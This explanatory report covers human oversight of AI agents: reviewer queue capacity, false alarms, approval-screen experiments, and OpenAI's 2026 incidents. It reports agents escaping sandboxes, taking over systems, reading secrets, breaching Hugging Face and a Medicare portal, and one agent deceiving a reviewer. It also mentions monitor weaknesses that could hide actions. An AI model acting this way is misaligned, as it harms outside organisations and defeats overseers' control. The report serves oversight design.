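Some cases will still reach a person however good the advance rules are, and she can judge them properly only if there aren't too many. HackerNoon, a technology site, gives a calculation credited to an unnamed analysis. Fifty agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour produce 1,000 calls. If 10 percent of those need approval, reviewers receive 100 requests an hour. At two minutes each, that is 200 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy 3.3 people working without breaks.

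Four reviewers would be too few, even though they would be busy only 83 percent of the time. Requests arrive unevenly, and reviewers can't use the idle time from a quiet minute in a busy one. With so little spare time, they could still be working on one sudden batch of requests when the next arrives.

Queueing theory gives a simple formula for a single reviewer. If requests arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random, the average wait before she opens a case is

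*s* × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *s* is the average review time and *u* is the share of her time that reviews take up. With two-minute reviews, the wait is 2 minutes when she is busy half the time, 18 minutes at 90 percent and 38 minutes at 95 percent. The bottom of the fraction is her spare time, so halving it roughly doubles the wait.

Four people who share one queue do better, but they run into the same problem:

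| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| 115 | 96% | 11 minutes |
| 119 | 99% | 59 minutes |

At 120 requests an hour the team has no spare time, and the queue grows without limit. The payment server in the earlier example could wait about 39 minutes for a decision. The team would usually decide in time at 115 requests an hour, but far too late at 119.

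Real queues are probably worse, since one attack can make many agents ask for approval at once. An attacker can also deliberately flood reviewers with harmless requests until they approve by habit, then slip in a dangerous one. HackerNoon reports that OWASP, a body that publishes security guidance, lists this as a method of attack. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to deceive a human reviewer and failed, according to TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*. Tony Garcia, the security chief interviewed in that article, expects ordinary overload to be the bigger threat for most organisations.

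### False alarms and benign triggers

Even a reviewer with enough time may have learned to ignore alarms. In 2013, attackers broke into the American retailer Target and installed software to steal customers' card details. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts that Target's new detection tool found the software and that the company's security operations centre in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off.

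The researchers surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs about how they regard such alarms. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often raise false alarms. The 99 percent in the title is one analyst's estimate, and the interviews suggest that most of those alarms were what interviewees called benign triggers, where the tool correctly matched a pattern but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold furniture listed as a "drop table". Those words are also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The SOC couldn't switch the alarm off, because a real attack might use the same words.

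An analyst who has closed the furniture alarm 50 times will probably close the next one without reading it. A person could instead decide once, in advance, by writing a rule that closes the alarm only when the words come from the shop's own product listing.

Interviews can't establish how common benign triggers are. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million alerts from one working SOC over four years to measure how common they are. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) cites that work for the claim that benign triggers cause most alarms.

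Moosmann and colleagues also tested twelve analysts at one European SOC, who had 30 minutes to judge six cases from the SOC's own records without AI help. They got 60 of 72 decisions right, or 83 percent. But four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed every case would have scored 67 percent. The analysts gave a valid reason for only 22 of the 60 correct decisions. Eleven analysts correctly classified a case that came from developers' ordinary network traffic, but only one could explain why it was harmless.

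Analysts often complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's list of machines. The researchers think the analysts struggled to find it under time pressure. The study was small and covered one SOC, but it exposes a weakness that an attacker could use. An analyst who closes a case because it looks normal may also close an attack that imitates normal traffic.

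### Automation bias outside and inside security

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from other fields. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Those drivers were on the loop, so the result is a warning about designs where an analyst watches agents work. It is weaker evidence about approval screens, because they wait for the analyst's answer.

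HackerNoon cites a 2025 review of 35 studies in fields such as healthcare and finance, whose most consistent finding was that people agreed with wrong AI recommendations. But the results depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Of the seven studies in which experts did tasks from their own jobs, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

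A SOC should therefore be careful about applying figures from online workers to its analysts. The main counter-evidence from security work is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested a Microsoft agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. Analysts with the agent improved their verdict accuracy by 77 percent compared with a control group. They also spent 53 percent more time on malicious emails and did not tend to rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. A SOC is also at greater risk when the agent calls an attack harmless and the analyst agrees than when both call a harmless email malicious.

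Such trials are rare. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes a platform for running them, noted that researchers had published few quantitative experiments on security analysts' performance.

### People approving agents' actions

Two experiments from 2026 tested approval of AI agents' actions, but neither used security staff. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

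Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

| What the screen contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool and its inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
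| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more evidence. Organising that evidence around the combined effect may have helped further, but this is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

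Better screens also take longer to review. The best one took twice as long as the short description, so the same team could review only half as many requests. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe and they had good reason to be suspicious. Reviewers may do worse in a SOC, where nearly every request is harmless.

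The other experiment fits less well with the case for deciding in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly about a trip. People who had to decide on each action let 40 percent of these through, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

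Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They let 60 percent of the excessive actions through, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the agent then asked, they approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they saw. Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead were allowed automatically by an "allow" rule.

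Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everybody approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which the study counts as excessive because the task didn't include it. Without that action, the group that decided on each action individually would have let through 32 percent instead of 40. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison was not fully random. Still, a SOC could easily repeat the mistake by writing advance rules that mostly end in "ask the analyst", which would leave its analysts with nearly all of the queue despite the work of writing the rules.

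### Estimating how much a reviewer can handle

The capacity calculation counts every minute of a reviewer's time equally, but she has less attention to spare in a crisis. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes estimating her cognitive load from her surroundings. Its setting is a submarine where the technician who runs the combat systems also watches security alerts from nearly a thousand devices.

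Simple rules would set her load to high when there is a torpedo in the water, when the submarine is tracking more than 15 vessels, or when it has manoeuvred three or more times in the past hour. The submarine already records all of this, so she wouldn't have to wear a sensor. A separate estimate, called exposure, rises when outside communications are active, because an attacker is then more likely to reach the network.

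The system would combine these estimates with the risk of each case and choose one of four responses. It could handle the case automatically and log it, show the technician only the riskiest step, ask her to check all of the AI's reasoning, or send the case to specialists on shore if the submarine is in contact. Minor alerts would not interrupt her during torpedo evasion with no outside connection, when load is high and exposure is low. She would see more of them during a routine communications window, because load is then low and exposure is high.

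Nobody has tested whether this works. Conklin and colleagues call their central claim, that these signals predict worse human review, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result", and their thresholds need calibration. Part of their design also looks risky. They exclude some alert counts from the load estimate because an attacker might influence them, but elsewhere they include "the alert volume itself" in the estimate of capacity. If that lets an attacker make the technician appear busier, he could get more cases handled automatically. They do propose keeping every automatically handled case for audit and sending the technician an occasional one to review.

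An ordinary SOC could test the idea more easily, because it already knows how many incidents are open, how long each analyst has been on shift and how many requests she answered in the past hour. It could check whether mistakes rise with any of these before using them to decide what she sees.

### Two screens for one account

A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can check whether it makes sense, but not whether it is true. The evidence should therefore come straight from the systems that recorded it. Hossain and colleagues use a separate recorder to capture the agent's tool calls, rather than relying on its description of them. Conklin and colleagues caution that an AI model's written reasoning often doesn't match the computation that produced its answer.

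She also needs the strongest alternative explanation, because an agent that has concluded an attack is under way may have collected only evidence that supports that conclusion. If the agent recommends closing a case, the alternative is that the attack is real. The screen should also show the harm that acting or waiting could cause, since she may know what an account does but not what depends on it that evening.

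None of this helps if the reviewer can't refuse. Dan Leiva, an adviser quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, argues that reviewers must be able to stop a decision without penalty, or nobody will do it. Pressure can also make analysts too cautious. Staff at outside monitoring companies told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts tend to report many alarms to customers for fear of missing one.

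Suppose that at 6:10 on a Friday evening an agent asks to disable the chief financial officer's account. Both of these screens are invented:

| Part | Poor screen | Good screen |
|---|---|---|
| Request | High-risk activity. Disable account? | Disable the chief financial officer's account. She can't sign in anywhere until a person restores it. |
| Reason for asking | None | An advance rule bars agents from disabling executives' accounts. |
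| Evidence | Risk score: 94 | Login service: sign-in from Singapore at 5:52. Mail server: new rule at 5:58 forwarding her mail to an outside address. Both entries link to the original records. |
| Rival explanation | None | She is travelling and forwards mail to herself. The travel system lists a flight that landed in Singapore at 4:30. |
| Not yet known | None | Who owns the outside address. Call her on the number in the staff directory. |
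| Chance of an attack | None | 70 percent, based on similar past cases |
| Costs | None | Disabling wrongly: $80,000, because she is due to sign a contract tonight. Waiting 30 minutes during an attack: $20,000. |
| Choices | Approve or reject | Disable the account; stop the forwarding and require a new sign-in with her physical security key ($50 if wrong); or wait. |
| No answer | None | At 6:25 the agent stops the forwarding and calls the deputy. |

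The 94 on the poor screen looks like near certainty, and a tired analyst may well approve. On the good screen, she can compare the expected costs. Waiting costs 70 percent of $20,000, or $14,000, while disabling the account costs 30 percent of $80,000, or $24,000. If the narrower action stops the leak, its expected cost is $15. She should choose it and call the officer. If the officer doesn't recognise the address, the analyst can disable the account with much better evidence.

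Garcia describes something similar in TechTarget. His company is building agents that sort through other agents' work and prepare a plan for the reviewer, including whom to call and what to ask. This preparation can also contain mistakes. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to find the combined effects shown on their screen caught 107 of 120 violations. Their volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment doesn't measure how people react to a wrong one. A detailed screen with a mistake in it might persuade an analyst more than a bare score would, so the links and the list of unknowns are worth including.

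Reading the good screen and calling the officer might take ten minutes. That is reasonable for an executive's account, but handling 100 requests an hour this way would take almost 17 people.

### Inconsistency and blame

Some critics think human approval makes automated systems worse. *The Accelerated Swivel Chair* (Bhasker, 2026) argues that a fully automated system makes systematic errors that engineers can trace, while adding people at critical points makes errors unpredictable and hard to audit. It also argues that approval gives a bad decision the false legitimacy of human judgement. The article is an opinion piece, but the European SOC provides some support. One of its six cases was a real connection to an attacker's server, and three of the 12 analysts got it wrong, so whether that SOC caught the attack could have depended on who was on shift.

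Automation isn't always consistent either. When Yan had a language model label the same tools ten times each, its action labels changed between runs for five of the ten difficult tools. A fixed rule that counts encrypted files is predictable in the way Bhasker describes, but an agent built on a language model may not be.

The objection about blame is harder to answer. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who in 2019 described people in automated systems as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and she says the human similarly "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails. Suppose the analyst clicks approve on the poor screen and the contract falls through. The company can blame her and leave the screen unchanged, because the log will contain her name and the time of her click, but probably not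 the 60 requests she had already answered that hour or the travel record that nobody showed her.

Adding a second approver might make this worse, because each may assume the other has checked. HackerNoon compares this with finance before 2008, when complex products passed through several layers of approval and each reviewer saw only part of the risk.

HackerNoon's alternative amounts to human before the loop, with live approval kept for the actions that need it most. The earlier arithmetic supports this: 100 two-minute decisions take 200 minutes, which is also enough time for 20 ten-minute decisions. With 20 cases instead of 100, the same staff could give each one the attention that the executive's account received. If the rules remove mostly harmless cases, a larger share of the remaining ones will be real attacks, and analysts will have less reason to expect a false alarm.

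Reducing the number of requests won't by itself restore judgement. In Yan's study, people who wrote rules saw an average of 11 requests instead of 18 but approved a larger share of the excessive ones. The evidence for better screens is stronger, since unsafe approvals in the other experiment fell by more than half between the barest screen and the best. A fair test for a SOC would combine fewer requests with better screens, but none of these studies tried that with working analysts.

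To partly address the problem of blame, organisations should log the screen exactly as the analyst saw it and the length of the queue at the time. An investigator can then tell whether the analyst ignored good evidence or never had any, and whether the person who set up the approval process should answer for the result.

### Keeping analysts in practice

Well-prepared cases still need someone who can judge them, and analysts traditionally learned to do that by working through routine alerts. Fern Halper, an industry analyst quoted in TechTarget, sees the same problem in call centres, where AI agents take over the junior work and the people who receive the difficult exceptions have never learned the process behind them. This is a practitioner's warning, not a measured effect in SOCs.

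Analysts could end up with little experience of real attacks. In the illustrative company with 450,000 alerts a year, the agent sent analysts 51 real attacks a year. Shared among six people, that is about one every six weeks each. A new analyst would also see each one only after the agent had gathered the evidence and proposed an answer.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a trial that avoided the problem by offering an AI companion only to analysts whom managers considered experienced. The researchers worked inside a SOC and built the companion to gather evidence and draft reports, while the analyst makes the final decision. Selecting experienced analysts is a sensible precaution for a trial, but a SOC that gives all its routine work to agents will eventually run short of them.

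Airlines face a similar difficulty with autopilots, and The Straits Times notes that they encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally. A SOC could have analysts investigate some alerts from the raw records and write down their reasons before they see the agent's report. Explaining is also a skill worth practising, since neither long experience nor high confidence guaranteed good explanations in the European SOC. The three best performers compared several log fields, checked them against the list of machines and looked for related events, all habits a senior analyst can teach.

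The capacity calculation has to include time for practice. If each analyst spends a tenth of her shift on it, the original requirement of 3.3 people rises to 3.7, and the team of four is busy 93 percent of the time. Conklin and colleagues suggest that operators review more cases themselves when their load is low, and a SOC could schedule practice in the same quiet hours.

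## When the system being watched is itself an AI agent

AI developers have to watch their own agents much as a SOC watches laptops. Before releasing a model, a developer tests what it can do, and some tests require agents to break into software inside a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access. These tests produce far more actions than people can read, so automated monitors read them, and people decide whether to stop a run, restrict its access, tell anyone it has affected or let it resume. OpenAI faced all these decisions in the summer of 2026, and the records of two incidents are detailed enough to show where the time went.

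### Three alerts before OpenAI made the connection

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while looking for answers to a hacking test that OpenAI had set them. OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report on the incident, with times in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders trace the activity to the test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
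| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of an internal software service. Responders find that agents have taken control of it, so they take it offline and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | At 00:06, agents reach the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. |
| 19 July | At 12:03, a third alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI. At 17:37, responders begin stopping the runs. |
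| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Most of the delay was in detection. The first data left Hugging Face's servers on the morning of 11 July, more than eight days before the third alert. Even that alert concerned later activity on OpenAI's own network rather than the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had meanwhile caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

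The human decision on 19 July took another five and a half hours. It came too late to help Hugging Face, but agents were still active inside OpenAI. Less than three hours after the alert, they had read 956 stored secrets, and within four they controlled one of OpenAI's host machines. OpenAI was comparatively quick to disclose, telling Hugging Face on the day it found the link.

The decisions of 27 June and 7 July probably mattered more than any of these delays. By 27 June, responders knew that agents were leaving each other messages through the internal service and using it to reach other systems. But the incident response leaders still didn't know about the messages, or why they mattered, when they dealt with the second alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts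 that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. A hacking test sets off hacking alerts even when it is working properly, so the on-call staff may have taken the scan for a benign trigger, like the furniture shop's "drop table" alarm.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack either. In early July OpenAI interrupted its tests and fixed the weakness it had found. The agents escaped through a different weakness within about a day of the restart. A rule for stopping therefore needs a rule for resuming that includes testing whether the agents can still escape.

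### 83 days between the Medicare breach and the warning

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI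 sent the email.

| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | More than 8 days from the first data leaving to the alert | Up to 54 days |
| Decision to stop | 5.5 hours after the alert | None, as OpenAI found the breach in a review of past runs |
| Telling the organisation affected | The day OpenAI found the link | At least 29 days after OpenAI knew |

A faster monitor would have shortened the 54 days but not the 29, because OpenAI already knew by then. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", which suggests it had been waiting for a fuller account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI now promises to notify those affected immediately.

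The wait also left the portal exposed. OpenAI's email described a weakness that anyone else could have used, and Services Australia could have started repairing it in August. A developer can make this decision in advance by requiring staff to phone a named security contact within a day of finding evidence and send the details later. Staff wouldn't need to know exactly what the agent took before phoning.

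### Checking the sequence as well as the step

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) appeared on 20 July, the same day the company connected its agents to Hugging Face. It describes employees' use of a model designed to work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI had paused this use after the model acted outside its limits. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results on a public GitHub page, following the instructions for the benchmark it was working on.

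Many safety controls check one action at a time. OpenAI found this insufficient for long sessions, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The volunteers who let an agent send raw invoices to an auditor had the same problem. OpenAI's new monitor follows the whole session. It can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether to let the model continue.

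The monitor pauses the session at once, and the user can take longer to decide whether to resume it. If she is asleep, the session stays paused until she returns. But she also wants her work finished, so she may not be a reliable judge of whether it is safe to continue. The agent may also try to mislead her, as one did in the UK AI Security Institute's test. A developer could let users resume sessions in minor cases and send any case that involves an outside system to the security team.

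Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. These results support restoring limited use by employees, though OpenAI had drawn on such failures when it designed the safeguards. They provide little evidence about the hacking tests, which took place in a different setting.

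### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has extended its monitoring, which previously did not cover every run in which a model used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Small detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more capable AI systems, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence.

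If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

If that rule had applied on 19 July, responders would have paused the test by about 12:33, two hours before agents read the stored secrets. But they would have had to know which run to pause, and OpenAI only later connected the alert to the hacking test. The company is now building tools that can halt runs by type of agent, workload or test. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

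OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face activity through its expanded monitoring as well. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. People could have used their full 30 minutes and still had over 29 hours left, so this attack left ample time for a human decision, provided the monitor raised the alert. The replay was a favourable test, because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for.

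In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI still paused training of its most capable models. It had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the September pause ended on 1 October.

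OpenAI prepared for this restart more thoroughly than it seems to have done in July. It had teams of agents try to escape from the training environment, then fixed the previously unknown weaknesses they found. Training resumed with stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. OpenAI says it will keep this restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't described those safeguards. Engadget also places the Hugging Face attack in a series of reports of AI misbehaviour that also involve Anthropic and Google.

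According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

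OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

### How a developer's position differs from a SOC's

When a SOC isolates the accountant's laptop, the attacker can still try another machine. A developer can stop the agent itself, because it controls the computers the agent runs on. That is much stronger containment, but it doesn't remove what the agent has already stolen. On 19 July, after an earlier group of agents had been stopped, agents running on a different OpenAI model found signing keys and code that the first group had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access.

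Finding every copy of a model can also take time. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. A developer that keeps an up-to-date list of where each model is running could find every copy faster.

Many agents can fail together because they share a model, its training and often the same task. In OpenAI's own runs, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another. Many agents were turning to the same forbidden help because they faced the same apparently impossible problems. One agent's misbehaviour is therefore evidence about the others, and stopping only its session may not be enough.

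The monitor may also have the same weaknesses as the agent it watches. Suppose one monitor misses 10 percent of dangerous runs. A second with the same miss rate would cut that to 1 percent if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If both monitors use the same underlying model and overlook the same things, close to 10 percent would still get through.

All three alerts in the Hugging Face timeline came from ordinary security and system monitoring, not from an AI reading the agents' reasoning. These tools missed a great deal, but they didn't depend on a model recognising another model's bad intentions. Developers should keep them running alongside the AI monitors.

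### Which stops to decide in advance

A developer could write these rules before a test begins, using the same parts as the ransomware rule:

| What the monitors find | Decided in advance | Left to people at the time |
|---|---|---|
| A run reaches the internet without permission | Pause the run and cut its network access | Whether to resume it |
| Agents gain administrator rights on a shared system | Pause every run that uses the system | Whether the repaired system has passed an escape test |
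| Agents in separate runs exchange stolen passwords | Pause every run on that model | Whether related models should stop too |
| Agents hold another organisation's passwords | Call its security team the same day | What else to tell it and the public |

On 10 July, an agent posted 14 sign-in keys belonging to Hugging Face users where other agents could find them. If a monitor had noticed, the last two rules would have stopped the runs and warned Hugging Face roughly 19 hours before the break-in.

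The threshold for acting also applies to pausing an AI agent's run. Suppose mistakenly pausing a healthy run costs $10,000 in idle computers and lost time, while a real escape would do $1 million of damage. The threshold is then about a 1 percent chance of escape, so the developer should pause on slight suspicion, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes sense. If the monitors wrongly paused 39 runs a month and correctly paused one, the mistakes would cost $390,000 and the correct pause would prevent $1 million of damage.

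A company-wide pause is much harder to reduce to a rule. If an unnecessary pause costs $30 million, the threshold for pausing is 97 percent when a necessary one would prevent $1 million of damage, but 23 percent when it would prevent $100 million. Nobody can reliably estimate that damage in advance, so the affected runs should be paused first and senior people should then decide whether to pause the rest. OpenAI doesn't put a price on its own pauses, but it says that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

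False pauses also annoy researchers, who may ask for a less sensitive monitor. OpenAI says it made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Some tuning is sensible, but a developer should replay known incidents after each change, because a monitor that interrupts less often may also miss more incidents.

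## Checking whether the division works

A company can claim that "AI handles speed and humans decide" even if its people don't really decide anything. A buyer, auditor or security chief can test the claim by sampling actions and finding out who or what decided each one, when, on what evidence and under which rule set in advance.

### Who decided

The sample should come from the systems that carried out the actions. An auditor who takes her list of disabled accounts from the agent's log will miss any that the agent disabled without logging. The login service records every disabled account, so she can sample 200 accounts from its records and look for the decision behind each one.

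A monthly report might count all three of these invented cases as accounts disabled "under human control":

| | An analyst decided | An advance rule decided | The agent decided and an analyst signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's request | 14:02:10 | 14:02:10 | 14:02:10 |
| Human decision | 14:06:40, by the analyst on shift | Three weeks earlier, by the rule's owner | 14:02:16, by the analyst on shift |
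| Evidence | The analyst opened the login and mail records | Software matched two outside records to version 4 of the rule | The analyst saw a risk score and opened nothing |
| Account disabled | 14:06:41 | 14:02:11 | 14:02:17 |

In the last column, the analyst had six seconds and a score, so she only approved a decision that the agent had already made. The lack of human judgement is even clearer in records where the account went offline before anyone approved the request, or where the request expired and the agent went ahead.

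Suppose that in 110 of the 200 cases somebody approved the action within ten seconds without opening a record. The company can still say that a person approved every action, but its records support a human decision in at most 90 cases. The true number may be lower, since an analyst can open a log entry without understanding it. But some quick approvals may be sound, for instance if the analyst had just investigated the same account. The auditor should therefore ask analysts to explain a few of their decisions, which those in the European SOC often could not do.

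The agent's evidence needs the same check. Elastic, which sells security software, warns in its research blog that the most dangerous failure is when a model gives a confident, fluent but wrong answer without ever running the query the answer supposedly rests on. An auditor can catch this by comparing the queries the agent reports running with those the log server recorded.

Records can't show whether a person could have stopped an action halfway. Gurtu (2026), in *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie*, advises buyers to ask vendors for a live demonstration of a person stopping an agent mid-action, with something at stake. For example, the buyer could have the agent start isolating ten test laptops, tell an analyst to stop it after the third, and count how many go offline. Gurtu heads Airrived and uses the article to promote the platform it sells for governing agents,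 but buyers can run this test on any product.

### What the measures hide

Most SOCs already collect figures on their agents' work. Each can look good for a bad reason:

| Measure | What a good figure may hide | What to check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to containment | A late first alert, or a few very slow cases | Time since the attacker's first action, and the slowest cases |
| Missed attacks | Nobody searched for them | Results from planted attacks |
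| Wrongful containment | Staff who put up with a false isolation and never reported it | A follow-up call after a sample of isolations |
| Share of cases escalated | An agent that closes cases it should pass on | A targeted review of closed alerts |
| Review time | Approval without reading | Which records the reviewer opened |
| Override rate | A reviewer who accepts everything | Drills with wrong recommendations |
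| Successful reversals | Mistakes that nobody noticed or tried to undo | Regular tests of every undo step |

Averages are a large part of what makes containment times misleading. If a SOC contains nine attacks in 3 minutes each and the tenth in 10 hours, its median time is 3 minutes, although the slow case may have done nearly all the damage. The mean is about 63 minutes, which is far from all ten actual times.

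The number of missed attacks is a difficult measure for a different reason. It rises when a SOC searches harder, so a manager who has to report a low number has a reason not to search.

A high rate of successful reversals can also mislead. Suppose analysts reconnect 99 of 100 wrongly isolated laptops within an hour, but the agent also wiped two laptops. The 99% success rate would leave out the wipes because nobody would have tried to reverse them.

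### Testing reviewers with wrong recommendations

The override rate is the share of the agent's recommendations that reviewers reject, and vendors often present a low one as proof of a good agent. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *g* the share of right ones that she rejects by mistake. The override rate is then

*er* + (1 − *e*)*g*.

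Two very different SOCs can have the same rate:

| | Good agent, attentive reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations, *e* | 1% | 10% |
| Wrong ones rejected, *r* | 90% | 10% |
| Right ones rejected, *g* | 1% | 1% |
| Override rate | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong recommendations approved, per 1,000 | 1 | 90 |

The security chief can tell these SOCs apart with a drill. Over a month, she slips 40 recommendations she knows are wrong into the ordinary queue. The attentive reviewer rejects about 36 of them and the inattentive one about 4, far too large a gap to be chance. Software intercepts any approvals of the planted recommendations, so no real account goes offline.

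The drill needs both false alarms and missed attacks. For example, the agent might recommend disabling the account of someone who signed in from abroad because she was travelling, or closing an alert about a staged attack. The mistakes should resemble ones the agent has really made, because a reviewer who spots an absurd recommendation may still miss a plausible one. The drill also needs some recommendations known to be right, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

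These results also give an estimate of how often the agent is wrong. If *o* is the ordinary override rate, rearranging the formula gives

*e* = (*o* − *g*) / (*r* − *g*).

With the figures above, the estimate is 1 percent for the attentive reviewer and 10 percent for the inattentive one. The second estimate is fragile because *r* and *g* are close together. If *g* were 1.5 percent, the estimate would drop to under 5 percent. A SOC should treat that estimate as a reason to investigate the agent, not as a measurement.

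Reviewers who know that drills happen may read more carefully, so the results are probably a best case. A security chief should tell the team that drills happen but not when, and report results for the whole team. If she disciplines individuals for accepting a planted error, they have an incentive to reject anything doubtful, including requests to stop real attacks.

### Why a clean sample says little

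Drills test the cases that reach a person, but the agent closes most alerts alone. The obvious check is to have an analyst reread a random sample of closed alerts. At the illustrative rate of 54 real threats in 450,000 alerts, a sample of 1,000 contains on average

1,000 × 54 / 450,000 = 0.12

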